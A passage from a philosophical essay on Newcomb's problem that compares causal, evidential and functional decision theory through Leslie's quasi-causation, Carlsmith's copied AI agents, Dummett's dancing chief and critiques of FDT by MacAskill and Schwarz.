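Leslie imagines himself in a prison, facing a screen that looks like a mirror but shows a computer replica of him. The payoffs are those of Lewis's dilemma, except that minutes of freedom replace dollars and confessing replaces taking the thousand. He has bitten his tongue and waved his arms, and the replica has copied him faithfully. A defender of confessing can point out that the computer might still go wrong at the last moment, and that confessing earns an extra thousand minutes whatever the replica does.

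Leslie answers by replacing the computer with an actor who watches him and tries to copy his choice, and nearly always succeeds. The payoffs are the same, so confessing still earns a thousand minutes more whatever the actor does. But it would be foolish to confess, because the actor would very probably confess too. The payoffs therefore show that confessing is better only if the other party's choice does not depend on one's own. Followers of CDT will say that this condition holds for the replica but not for the actor, since only the actor responds causally to Leslie's choice. The example does not refute them, but they must now defend the claim that only causal dependence matters.

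Leslie also applies the argument to imperfect replicas. One computer might replicate him exactly but fail 8% of the time because of an irregular power supply. Another might fail 8% of the time because its model of him is crude. He thinks this difference should not affect his choice. He also regards other people as crude replicas of him, so he thinks quasi-causation matters in ordinary life.

How crude a replica can be depends on the payoffs. Suppose that confessing alone adds just one minute to the million. Lewis's formula then puts the threshold at (1 + 0.000001)/2, or 0.5000005. At exactly that reliability, the two choices are worth the same:

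Not confessing: 0.5000005 × 1,000,000 = 500,000.5 minutes

Confessing: 1 + 0.4999995 × 1,000,000 = 500,000.5 minutes

Any correlation above one in a million between the two prisoners' choices favours not confessing. Leslie thinks it would be science fiction to say that no such correlation could exist.

Such a correlation may well exist, but it would be very hard to measure. The random error in an estimated correlation shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so reducing it to one in a million would take about a trillion pairs of prisoners. With fewer pairs, nobody could tell whether the true correlation was slightly positive or slightly negative.

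The two computers may also differ in whether their errors depend on what Leslie is thinking. Power failures don't, but a crude model might be right 92% of the time because it captures his habits, and go wrong when he follows an unusual argument about quasi-causation. Its overall record would then be a poor guide to its accuracy when he needs it.

### Why the act does not reach the genes

Two people's behaviour can match without quasi-causation. If one person swallows twenty aspirins hoping for a cure and another swallows twenty hoping to die, they act alike, but not because they are alike in any relevant way.

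Leslie uses identical twins to illustrate another limit on quasi-causation. Suppose that certain genes cause a serious disease and also incline people to smoke, as in decision theory's smoking lesion case. By smoking, one twin may quasi-cause the other to smoke, because the same genes influence both. He does not quasi-cause his twin to have those genes or to fall ill. Leslie's rule is that an act can quasi-cause behaviour that arises from similar causal factors, but not the factors themselves. For the same reason, a colonel who refuses the order does not quasi-cause the training behind the refusals.

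The rule fits the idea that quasi-causation holds between replicas, since a gene is not a replica of an act. It fits less well with Leslie's explanation of ensuring, which is that he ensures the double's throw because the double would throw if he did. Suppose the agent in the two-run case took both boxes at noon, with its inputs and its likeness to the replica held fixed. Then the replica would have taken both boxes at nine, and the program they share would be one that takes both boxes on those inputs. The noon choice guarantees this fact about the program as firmly as it guarantees what the replica did, so Leslie needs a reason to count one guarantee and not the other. Bets on the remote past raise the same difficulty in a more extreme form.

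Leslie might reply that genes only make smoking more likely, so a twin who didn't smoke might still have had them, whereas an exact replica cannot act differently from its original. But this reply would also rule out quasi-causation between imperfect replicas, and Leslie holds that nearly all real quasi-causation is imperfect.

### Whiteboards light-years apart

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion from a case with two computer programs. The agent is a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of it and gives both exactly the same inputs, including a simulated room with a whiteboard and markers. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself. They are too far apart for any signal to pass between them before they choose.

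The payoffs are again those of the prisoner's dilemma, and CDT recommends taking the $1,000. Suppose the agent starts out 99% confident that its copy will take the $1,000. CDT then values sending at $10,000, from the 1% chance of receiving the million, and taking at $11,000. Carlsmith objects that CDT compares the acts using figures the agent knows are wrong. If the agent sends the money, it should expect $1,000,000 rather than $10,000, because its copy will have sent the money too.

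Carlsmith imagines that the agent wants certain words to appear on its copy's whiteboard. It only has to write them on its own board. If someone offered it ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, it would fail, whatever it tried. Carlsmith says that the agent controls what its copy writes, though he agrees that it has no causal effect on the copy.

Carlsmith then applies the idea to time. Suppose someone copies the agent's state on Monday, and the agent makes a choice on Friday. The agent then runs an untouched copy of its Monday state on the same inputs and watches it make the same choice. Carlsmith says that by choosing on Friday, the agent decided what would always have been true of that Monday state. Leslie's rule allows the agent to quasi-cause the stored copy's choice, but not the Monday state that produced it. But Carlsmith is willing to say that the agent in some sense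 chooses the past itself.

### Control or good news?

EDT also recommends sending the money, but for a simpler reason. Learning that it had sent the money would be excellent news for the agent, because it would then know that its copy had sent it too. A follower of EDT doesn't have to decide whether the agent controls or ensures anything. Carlsmith only weakly prefers EDT to CDT, and he is more confident that one should cooperate with an exact copy than that either theory is right.

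Leslie says that he does more than give himself evidence, and his rule about genes implies that he should sometimes reject EDT's advice. Suppose a predictor runs no replica but tests people for a gene that inclines them to take one box, and puts in the million for those who carry it. Its predictions are right 75% of the time whichever way people choose, and the agent has no other evidence about its own genes. EDT then favours one box by $499,000. On Leslie's rule, the agent's choice cannot quasi-cause the gene, and the million depends only on the gene, so taking both boxes gains $1,000. Leslie says he would take one box against a predictor that was right only 60% of the time, but his rule supports this only if the predictor relies on something like a replica.

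Carlsmith suggests telling the cases apart by his own sense of control, which is strongest when he can do anything he likes, for any reason, and the match still holds. The whiteboards meet this condition, because the copy will do the same as the agent even if the agent writes nonsense or draws a demon kitten. The gene test would not, because a player who chose on a whim would soon break the connection between gene and choice. This gives some support to Leslie's claim that ensuring something differs from merely having evidence of it. Acting on a whim resembles an experiment in which someone moves a lever at random to see what else moves. But the experimenter must make sure that whatever moves the lever does not also move the rest of the machine, and the copy has the same whims as the agent.

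### The attic and the prison camps

Carlsmith also describes a case that makes him want to take both boxes. The predictor, Grandpappy Omega, is the agent's long-dead great-grandfather, who was right about 80% of the time. He left the boxes in the attic for the agent to open on its eighteenth birthday. Under EDT, taking one box has an expected value of $800,000 and taking both has an expected value of $201,000. But the $1,000 is visible through the glass, Omega made his prediction before the agent was born, and it seems absurd to leave the money there. Even after carrying the opaque box downstairs and opening it, the agent could go back up for the $1,000, whatever the box contained.

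If the great-grandfather had used a replica, its behaviour would match the agent's on this second trip only if the replica also had a chance to make one. A predictor that watched the replica choose and then switched it off would learn nothing about what the agent does after opening the box. The agent could take one box, find the million and climb the stairs again. Even on Leslie's view, the agent's acts ensure what the replica did only in the situations that both of them faced.

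Voting is an everyday example of a weak match, and both Leslie and Carlsmith discuss it. Suppose a party has ten million supporters, and 600 of a random sample of 1,000 vote. Another supporter, who regards herself as one more random member of the group, should estimate turnout at 601/1001 if she votes and 600/1001 if she stays at home. The difference is about a tenth of a percentage point, or roughly 10,000 votes. Under EDT, all of these votes count in favour of voting, even if the polls have closed everywhere else. Leslie says that by voting he may quasi-cause ten, a hundred or a thousand others to vote. He concedes that some of them will support the other party, since they too are willing to get out of bed to vote.

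The estimate of 10,000 depends on her being a random member of the group, but a woman who votes in order to raise turnout elsewhere is not one. Most of the others voted out of habit or loyalty. Carlsmith, crediting the researcher Abram Demski, also argues that the more someone's choice depends on unusual decision theory, the less it should match the choices of people who have never heard of it.

In Carlsmith's most extreme example, a man reads about prison camps in the First World War and hopes that the guards were as kind as the historical evidence allows. He and the guards are all human, with similar genes and perhaps similar ways of making decisions. Should he be a little kinder today so that the guards will have been kinder then? Carlsmith does not say yes, and wonders whether anyone who did would be crazy. But he treats how strongly the man's choices are connected to the guards' as an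 open empirical question. Leslie seems committed to the same attitude, since he says that a person tempted to murder may have some quasi-causal grip on similar people centuries earlier or later.

The connection between the man's conduct and the guards' is surely very weak. Fear, orders and shortages shaped the guards' conduct, and he faces none of these. He can learn far more about the guards from letters and diaries from the camps than from his own behaviour. If he is kind for the sake of the prisoners of 1916, he learns mainly about people who would be kind for that reason, and few of the guards can have been among them.

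### Finding out and then doing otherwise

Black's objection to backward causation, the bilking argument, is an obvious test for this view. Garrett (2022), in *Max Black and Backwards Causation*, notes that the philosopher Antony Flew introduced the term in 1954, two years before Black's article, and that Black gives two arguments. Black imagines that Houdini calls heads or tails a minute before someone tosses a coin, and is always right. The call does not affect the toss, and nothing else causes both. The question is whether the toss could be causing the earlier call.

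Black points out that someone could wait for the call and then not toss the coin. Calls of exactly the same kind would then sometimes be caused by a later toss and sometimes not, which he finds hard to reconcile with the way we talk about causes. He also imagines someone who learns to control how the coin lands and tries to make it contradict Houdini's call. If this person succeeds, Houdini is not always right. If this person cannot do it, the call must be influencing the toss, which would be a strange case of forward causation, not backward causation.

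Garrett rejects both arguments. The same kind of event can have different causes on different occasions, as when a backup switch turns on a light that another switch usually controls. So when someone prevents the toss, perhaps that act causes the call. He admits that the laws of such a world would be wildly disjunctive. An occasional contradiction also doesn't show that the toss fails to cause the call when nobody interferes.

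Leslie does not need this defence, because he never says that the noon choice causes the earlier one. His cases also fail to meet one of Black's conditions, since the agent and its replica have a common source. If an agent tries to act differently from its replica without knowing what the replica did, and fails, this shows only that the two choices have causes in common, which Leslie accepts.

The harder case is when the agent finds out what its replica did. The philosopher Michael Dummett (1964) describes a similar case in *Bringing About the Past*. He imagines a tribe that sends its young men on a lion hunt to prove their courage. They travel for two days, hunt for two and spend two returning. The chief dances on all six days to make them brave, although the hunt is over after the fourth day.

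Someone might tell the chief that the men have already been either brave or cowardly, so his dancing now is either unnecessary or futile. Dummett compares this to the argument, popular in London during the bombing, that there is no point in going to the shelter because either a bomb will kill you or it won't. The fatalist infers from "you will survive" that you will survive even if you take no precautions, and from this that precautions would achieve nothing. Dummett allows the first inference on a loose reading of "if". But on that reading it may also be true that you will be killed if you take no precautions, so the second inference fails. The chief can likewise reply that the men were brave but would not have been if he were not going to dance.

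An agent can use this reply against someone who says only that the box is already full or empty. The reply does not answer a follower of CDT, who can point out that going to the shelter causes survival, while leaving the $1,000 does not cause the box to be full.

Dummett then challenges the chief to dance after observers have reported that the men were cowards. If he dances, his dancing has failed to make them brave. If his legs refuse to move, it seems that the men's bravery makes his dancing possible, not the reverse. In a third outcome, the chief dances and it later emerges that the observers lied. If this happened often enough, the chief might reasonably stop trusting reports of cowardice whenever he meant to dance. Dummett concludes that the chief cannot hold all three of these beliefs, shown with their counterparts in the two-run case.

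| Belief | The chief | The agent at noon |
|---|---|---|
| The act goes with the past event | When he dances, the men have usually been brave | When it takes one box, its replica has done so too |
| The act is in the agent's power | He can dance whenever he chooses | It can take one box or two |
| The agent can learn of the event independently of what it intends to do | Observers report to him | It can look in the box at eleven |

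Most people would give up one of the first two beliefs. Dummett knows of no argument that would force the chief to do so if he preferred to give up the third.

The agent can instead qualify the first belief, since looking in the box gives it an input that its replica lacked, so the two no longer match. Dummett considers a similar answer from the chief, that dancing works only when the dancer doesn't know the outcome. He does not let the chief give it, because the chief's idea of causation would then be too unlike ours to teach us anything. Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, argues that bringing about the past makes sense without any limit on what the agent knows. In his later article, he calls the ignorance condition ad hoc, since a falling tree could prevent the coin toss as well as an informed person could.

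The condition does look ad hoc for a dancing chief, since it is hard to see why his ignorance should matter to young men two days' journey away. For a replica, it follows from the definition, because knowledge that only the noon replica had would end the match. A tree falling into the noon room would end it too, unless one had also fallen in at nine.

We could try to restore the match by giving the replica the same information. Suppose each room has a screen that truthfully reports what the replica chooses, and the replica sees the report before choosing. Whether this is possible depends on the program.

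| How the program responds to the report | Reports that can be true |
|---|---|
| It takes one box whatever the screen shows | "One box" |
| It takes two boxes whatever the screen shows | "Two boxes" |
| It does what the screen shows | Either |
| It does the opposite | None |

An agent that shares all its inputs with its replica cannot contradict a true report of what the replica did. If the agent were determined to do the opposite of any reported action, the replica would have seen the same report and done the opposite too, so the report would be false.

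This protects quasi-causation from bilking, but it means that the agent has power over the past only while it doesn't know what happened. An assistant who watched the replica act at nine knows by eleven what is in the box, without asking what the agent intends. If the assistant tells the agent, the agent can no longer settle what happened at nine, although nothing about nine o'clock has changed. A defender can answer that ordinary choices in a deterministic world are similar, since someone who knew enough could predict them, and telling the person the prediction might lead him to choose differently. But then the agent influences the past only in whatever sense people in such a world influence a future that others could already know.

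### Who controls whom?

The relation also runs in both directions, so if the noon choice quasi-causes the replica's choice at nine, the replica's choice quasi-causes the one at noon. Leslie accepts this and thinks it prevents a mistake in counting. Suppose ten million voters are exact replicas of one another. Each ensures that all ten million vote, so adding up what each ensures would give a hundred trillion votes. There are only ten million, because everyone ensures the same votes. Leslie concludes that responsibility does not shrink when many people share it in this way. Each voter who stays at home is responsible for the party's entire defeat, and a murderer in the symmetric universe ensures two deaths although he causes only one.

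Ordinary control runs in one direction. When a woman steers a car, the wheels follow her intentions, not the other way around. No such asymmetry shows whether the agent or its replica is in control. The replica chose three hours earlier, but Leslie does not think this gives it priority. Carlsmith concludes that neither copy is the other's puppet, since each is free to write whatever it likes.

In the two-run case, the predictor ensures that the agent and the replica will make the same choice, but it doesn't control which choice they make. It has to run the replica to find out what the agent will choose, and only the agent and the replica weigh the reasons for taking one box or two.

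To the agent at noon, its own choice seems to lead and the replica's to follow. The replica could have said the same at nine, with as much justification. If both are right, "leading" describes how the situation looks to whoever is deliberating, and doesn't identify one run as the source of the other's choice. The agent can still use the connection, because it knows that taking one box goes with a full box and taking two goes with an empty one, and it can choose between those outcomes. But EDT relies on the same connection without appealing to control.

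*Notes on "Can you control the past?"*, a reply to Carlsmith, argues that the whiteboards seem magical because of a faulty framing of who "you" are. If the agent is not simply the system in one of the rooms, it may be a mistake to ask how one room controls the other. The third view develops this idea by treating both choices as the output of a single computation.

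## Third view: the agent chooses for every run of one computation

On the third view, the agent at noon and its replica at nine are like two working calculators that show the same answer to the same sum, though neither makes the other show it. Both run one computation on the same inputs, and what each does depends on the output. The agent should therefore ask which output would have the best results across every run of the computation.

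Gary Drescher explored an early version of the idea in *Good and Real* (2006), as did the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, turned it into the rule that most later debate is about.

### Depending on an output

Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of calculators adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees one calculator show 7336 can be fairly sure that any other will show it too. The match doesn't require the common history that two calculators on Earth have, since a calculator that aliens built on the far side of the universe would also show 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two systems "subjunctively depends" on a function when both systems compute it. They take no position on what sort of thing a function is.

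Many matches don't come from a shared computation. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, replacing the Paris one with a green one would leave the Tokyo one pink. In the smoking lesion case, the lesion that causes both smoking and disease doesn't compute anyone's decision. FDT therefore recommends smoking, as CDT does. In Newcomb's problem, it recommends taking one box, as EDT does.

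Yudkowsky's earlier argument for treating the two problems differently compares the commitments an agent would make in advance. A follower of CDT would commit to taking one box before the prediction is made, but it would refuse to commit to not smoking, even before the disease develops, because that commitment would not improve its prospects.

Leslie drew nearly the same distinction, but he had trouble explaining why an act should settle what a replica did but not what their shared program is like. On the third view, the agent supposes that the program's output varies, and both the agent's act and the replica's follow from that output.

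### The rule and its diagram

FDT's rule can be written as follows:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a for which E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) is greatest

P stands for the agent's beliefs, x for what it has observed, and E(V) for the expected value of the outcome. G is a diagram whose arrows show what depends on what. The "do" operation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets one item in the diagram to a chosen value, recalculates everything reached by the arrows leading out of it, and leaves the rest unchanged. The formula refers to itself, but this is harmless because the agent can ask what would follow from a given output before it knows what its output is.

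In the same notation, CDT's rule is:

CDT(P, G, x) = the act a for which E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x) is greatest

Here "Obs = x" means that the agent has updated its beliefs on what it observed.

In the two-run case, the diagram starts with the program's output on the inputs from the room. Two paths lead from it to the payoff. One goes through the replica's choice at nine and then the contents of the box at ten. The other goes through the agent's choice at noon.

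CDT intervenes on the noon choice, which affects only the payoff. The contents of the box stay the same, so taking both boxes gains $1,000. FDT intervenes on the computation's output, which changes both choices and therefore the contents of the box, so it values the two options as EDT does. With an ordinary predictor who is right 99% of the time, the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

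Nothing at noon causes anything at nine. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that a follower of FDT can accept modern physics and deny that any signal travels backwards in time.

Unlike the first view, FDT counts the effects of a single output on both the prediction and the later act, so the gain from taking one box is $999,000 rather than $499,500. It also doesn't require the agent to care about another run's winnings. A selfish agent facing an exact twin in Lewis's dilemma declines the $1,000, because in the diagram both choices follow from the same output.

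### Who "I" refers to

In a reply to Carlsmith's *Can you control the past?* (2021), Soares argues that the whiteboards seem magical because of a mistake about who "you" are. If the same mind is running in two rooms and has seen the same things in both, he says, there is no further fact about which one is really you, and both bodies move when you act.

Soares compares this to someone about to look at a quantum coin, assuming that she will split into a person who sees heads and a person who sees tails. Before she looks, it makes no sense to ask which of the two she already is. His answer poses a difficulty for the first view, which must assign a probability to the agent being the earlier run.

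Exact copies of a whole mind are rare, so Soares also distinguishes a person from the decision algorithm that the person uses for simple problems. He imagines a predictor called Omicron, who has no idea what someone will draw on a whiteboard but can easily tell whether he will take one box. Omicron has run that person's algorithm by reasoning correctly about the decision, even though she hasn't run the whole person.

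Soares concludes that he personally does not control the past. His decision algorithm controls what comes after each of its runs, including some events that come before its later runs. It cannot affect anything before its earliest run. In the two-run case, the program can affect the box at ten, but not anything that happened at eight.

Carlsmith was only partly persuaded. If his algorithm were also running in a squid-like creature ten light-years away, he would still feel that he controlled something other than himself. Soares compared the situation to a game in which two hunters do best if both go after a stag. Each does the same calculation and chooses the stag, so the calculation determines both choices without either hunter controlling the other. Carlsmith thought their disagreement was nearly just about terminology.

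That seems right about the word "control", since both men expect the same events and would choose the same way with the whiteboards. But they set different limits on what an agent can choose. Carlsmith was willing to say that an agent in some sense chooses the stored Monday state from which it developed, even though that state existed before the computation on Friday's inputs had run anywhere.

The limit also separates FDT from EDT. In what Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether it does, then sends her a letter asking for $1,000 in either of two cases: the house is sound and she will pay, or the house has termites and she won't.

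Once she has the letter, EDT recommends paying, because anyone who receives it and pays must have a sound house. FDT recommends refusing, because her policy determines when she gets letters but does not affect the termites, which do not depend on anyone's reasoning about her. If t is the probability of termites before any letter arrives, a policy of paying has an expected cost of t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000, and a policy of refusing has an expected cost of t × $1,000,000. CDT also recommends refusing.

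### Policies that determine which runs exist

Commenting on Carlsmith's essay, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that an agent's policy can determine which runs of it exist, as well as what they do. He imagines five distant rooms, numbered from 1 to 5 on the outside. Each copy of the agent writes a whole number on a blackboard, and a room contains a copy only if the room's number differs by at most one from the number the agent would write. A policy of writing 3 puts copies in rooms 2, 3 and 4, a policy of writing 6 puts a copy only in room 5, and a policy of writing 7 leaves all the rooms empty.

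Nesov takes this as a reason to think of the agent as the algorithm. A copy in room 5 can hardly control whether there is anyone in room 5, but the algorithm's output does determine whether anyone is there. His other example is a grandfather who has children only if he predicts that his grandchildren will take one box.

FDT can recommend that a grandchild leave $1,000 behind in order to have been born. This seems odd because she is alive to face the boxes, so she already knows that her grandfather had children. The reasoning is easier to follow in a case where the agent can see what the predictor did.

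### A full box in plain view

In the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Drescher, the agent can see what is in both boxes. One holds $1,000. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the other only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing both boxes full. She is right 99% of the time. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

| Rule | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both | Recommendation |
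|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Take both |
| EDT | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Take both |
| FDT | $990,010 | $11,000 | Take one |

CDT and EDT both take as given that the million is there. An FDT agent that sees a full box varies its program's output on the input "full box", but does not discard the cases in which the box is empty.

Suppose that output is to take one box. In 99% of cases the predictor foresees this and the agent gets $1,000,000. In the other 1% she leaves the box empty, and the agent, seeing that, takes both and gets $1,000. The average is $990,010. Suppose instead the output is to take both. In 1% of cases the predictor errs and the agent gets $1,001,000. In the other 99% the agent finds the box empty and gets $1,000, so the average is $11,000.

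The first view can sometimes justify leaving the $1,000 too. A predictor who relies on a replica must show it a full box to find out what it does on seeing one. The agent might then be the replica at nine, looking at a mock-up, so a follower of CDT who cares about the noon run would leave the $1,000. But if the predictor reasoned about the agent's program without creating anything that the agent might be, the agent can be sure that the million is real, and only FDT recommends leaving the $1,000.

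Yudkowsky and Soares defend this view with Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert. A driver will take him to the city if she believes he will pay her $1,000 on arrival, and she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Under both CDT and EDT, he should not pay once he is in the city. If he knows beforehand that he will follow either theory, he can't honestly promise to pay, and she leaves him to die.

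Many people think the hitchhiker should pay, although his problem has the same structure as the transparent boxes. They may be moved by gratitude or the duty to keep a promise, neither of which applies to the boxes. But the two authors argue that it is irrational to need a binding commitment to do well. A follower of EDT would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the box was full.

### Why critics call it a certain loss

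The philosopher William MacAskill wrote *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* because academic decision theorists had said little publicly about a theory that many in the online rationality community took seriously. Carlsmith cites MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each option would pay should choose the one that pays most. An agent looking at two full boxes is certain that taking both pays $1,000 more.

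Soares denies that FDT breaks this principle. If the predictor is perfect, nobody ever takes both boxes after seeing them full, so taking both and getting $1,001,000 contradicts the description of the case. Someone who imagines doing so makes the same mistake as a prisoner who imagines taking the money while his exact twin declines.

He adds that a problem with a fallible predictor can be split into a part where the predictor reasoned correctly and a part where she didn't. The decision theories agree on how to combine the parts, so any disagreement must be about the part where she reasoned correctly. Carlsmith suggested that the critic would then object to a false belief about what would happen if the agent took both boxes, which is worse than forgoing $1,000. Soares accepted this as a fair objection to his position, though he thinks it is mistaken.

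The disagreement is starkest when the agent can tell that the predictor has made an error. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer with information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000, and she starts it only if she predicts he will pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1,000, and a policy of refusing costs an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900. FDT therefore recommends refusing if her error rate is below one in a thousand.

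When a firm follower of FDT receives the demand, he can infer that he is one of the nine in ten thousand. Refusing will cost him $1,000,000 and paying would cost $1,000, yet under FDT he should still refuse. His situation is consistent, because a few people do end up in it. A defender of FDT has to say that he should still give weight to the cases in which his refusal would have prevented the demand, although he knows that his is not one of them.

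Carlsmith doubts that much of substance is left to dispute. Everyone agrees that it is better to be the sort of person who pays the driver, and that one should make a binding commitment if possible. He thinks the only remaining question is whether to call the payment itself rational. That may be true for someone designing an agent in advance, but a victim who has already received the demand must still decide whether to pay, whether or not he calls paying rational.

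### Supposing that a computation had a different output

A deterministic program that takes one box on certain inputs does so by logical necessity. Supposing that it took both boxes on those inputs is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossibility a counterpossible.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay illustrated the difficulty with two identical programs that have both taken the $1,000. If we suppose that one of them declined it, we can prove that the other would have declined too. But this supposition contradicts what the program did, and anything follows from a contradiction, so we can also prove that the other would still have taken the money.

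Yudkowsky and Soares admit that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is that it lacks a satisfactory account of such conditionals. They reply that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproven conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is probably contradictory. The comparison is imperfect, because the mathematicians don't know which of the two is contradictory. An agent that has followed the argument for taking one box is nearly certain what its program outputs, and must still suppose that it outputs the opposite.

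Logicians are still working on counterpossibles, as in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). FDT also needs a diagram showing which facts would change if the program's output were different. Pearl has a method for working out causal diagrams from observation and experiment, but the two authors had no such method for FDT's diagrams, and they called this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

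In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that he refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and that he thinks their account is wrong. In a later exchange, he called FDT an underdeveloped sketch and doubted that anyone could spell it out properly.

A defender can answer that CDT relies on impossible suppositions too. When an agent following CDT compares its options against a perfect predictor, it imagines the predictor failing on this one occasion. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with a man in Damascus who learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death has already perfectly predicted where the man will be and written down that city as their meeting place. The man can stay, or flee to Aleppo at a cost of $1,000, and he values survival at $1,000,000. FDT recommends staying, since Death will meet him in whichever city he chooses.

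CDT treats what Death wrote as fixed, so it recommends fleeing if the man expects to stay and staying if he expects to flee. One way to resolve this instability leaves him 50.05% confident that he will stay. Someone then offers him, for $1, a truly random coin that Death cannot predict. The coin would give him a real 50% chance of survival, but he declines because CDT already values his options as if he had that chance.

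*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* denies that the two theories are in the same position. It argues that CDT doesn't hold the world's initial conditions fixed, so it never involves a world whose initial conditions determine one act while the agent performs another. Even if this is wrong, the suppositions differ in kind. For a person to act differently, a law of nature or an earlier event might have to be different, which is not a contradiction, whereas it is a contradiction for the same program to give a different output on the same inputs.

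### Which computation is the agent?

Calculators of different designs can do the same sum, so the computation cannot be a particular mechanism. If it were the agent's whole mind, a single stray thought would mean nobody else was running it. But if we describe it loosely enough to cover everyone who has ever faced two boxes, it won't determine what any of them does. Nesov asks which algorithm an agent is, if it is an algorithm at all, and warns that an agent can lose its influence over other runs by thinking too much.

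This matters for the twins in blue and red hats. Under a literal reading of FDT, the first twin considers varying the program's output on inputs that include a blue hat. The other twin's inputs include a red hat, so his choice might stay the same, in which case the first twin should take the $1,000. FDT can recommend declining the money only if it treats both choices as the output of a smaller computation that ignores hats. The formula doesn't specify when to do this, so whoever draws the diagram has to decide.

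With the usual prizes, a rough answer is often enough. Carlsmith's great-grandfather was right 80% of the time, perhaps partly by reasoning about the agent's decision and partly by knowing the family. Let s be the probability that his prediction depended on the output of the agent's computation. The gain from taking one box is then

s × $1,000,000 − $1,000

which is positive whenever s is above 1/1000. If the larger prize were only $2,000, s would have to be above one half, and it would matter a great deal which computation he had in mind.

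Soares answers that in simple games the relevant computation is a small core that many people share. He concedes that when someone is still torn between decision theories, much more of their individual thinking goes into the choice. An earlier predictor is then less likely to have run the same computation, so the argument for taking one box is weakest for people who are undecided about it.

### From which earlier standpoint?

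With the transparent boxes, FDT evaluates the options using the beliefs the agent had before it saw the million. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to apply their rule to whole policies, which assign an act to every possible input. How much of what it now knows should the agent set aside when it judges a policy?

Carlsmith presses the question with a digit of pi that a predictor has not yet looked up. If it turns out to be odd, she will ask the agent for $1,000. If it is even, she will give the agent $1,000,000, provided she predicts that it would have paid had the digit been odd. The digit is odd, and she asks for the money. Judged by someone who thinks odd and even equally likely, a policy of paying is worth

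1/2 × $1,000,000 − 1/2 × $1,000 = $499,500

Someone who knows the digit would judge that paying loses $1,000. The agent may never have known about the offer without also knowing the digit, so perhaps nobody was ever in a position from which paying looks better.

Going further back does not obviously help. As a child, the agent may have belonged to a religion that it now rejects, and Carlsmith sees no reason for it to be bound by the policies it would have chosen then. Nesov adds that an agent that sets aside too much of what it knows has to consider so many possible states of knowledge that its actual runs can no longer carry out the reasoning. One proposal is to use only what the agent and its predictors know in common about each other. In the two-run case, that would plausibly include the set-up but not what is in the box.

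Schwarz would rather change what an agent wants than change its decision theory. If he were building an agent to do well for itself, he would make it care about other people and about its own integrity. Such an agent could pay the driver to keep its word, without reasoning from any earlier standpoint. But the agent in the two-run case has made no promise to anyone, so caring about its integrity gives it no reason to leave the $1,000.

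## Fourth view: nothing done now influences the past

Suppose the predictor's replica was a pattern of beads on an abacus. The agent is sure that beads have no beliefs, so it is certain that it is the later run and that the predictor filled the box or left it empty two hours ago. The first view then gives it no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. Causalists, who follow CDT, think it has no other reason to do so either. They accept that its choice will match the replica's but still recommend taking both boxes.

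### The dominance argument

The argument for taking both has five steps.

1. At ten, the predictor either put in the million or did not.
2. If it did, taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking one pays $1,000,000.
3. If it did not, taking both boxes pays $1,000 and taking one pays nothing.
4. Nothing the agent does at noon influences whether the million is there.
5. Whatever the box contains, the agent will therefore be $1,000 better off if it takes both than it would have been if it had taken one.

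The argument does not depend on the predictor being wrong. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), by the mathematics columnist Martin Gardner, includes Nozick's response to letters from readers of *Scientific American*. Many had objected that the predictor would foresee this argument and leave the box empty. Nozick answered that people who accept the argument expect to get only $1,000 and still think it best to take both boxes.

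Nozick also imagined a friend who sits behind the boxes and can see into the opaque one through its open back. She is not allowed to speak, but the agent knows that she would advise taking both boxes, whatever she sees. Neal asks why the agent should not follow advice that they know a better-informed friend would give.

A physicist who wrote to Gardner suggested that the box might be neither full nor empty until someone opens it, as an electron may have no definite path until someone measures it. Nozick replied that it would then matter a great deal whether someone had been staring into the box from behind for a week, but it does not seem to.

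If the replica is perfect and the friend sees the million, she can infer that the agent is about to take one box. If she shouted "take both", the agent would no longer match its replica and could leave with $1,001,000. But if the agent only imagines her advice, its replica has imagined it too, and an agent programmed to follow that advice will find the box empty. The causalist accepts this and replies that, since the box is already empty, taking both still gains the agent $1,000.

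### Evidence and influence

The fourth step is essential because dominance reasoning gives bad advice when an act influences the state of the world. For example, a student might reason that she will either pass or fail, that she would enjoy a free evening in both cases, and that she should therefore not study.

Dominance also depends on how one divides the possibilities. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) sets out Newcomb's problem with different columns.

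| | Predictor was right | Predictor was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act is now better in both columns, and taking one box looks better if the predictor is usually right. Nozick therefore needed a rule for when dominance reasoning applies. He considered allowing it only when the probabilities of the states are the same whichever act the agent chooses. This rule would exclude dominance reasoning for the original table, but he rejected it because of the following case.

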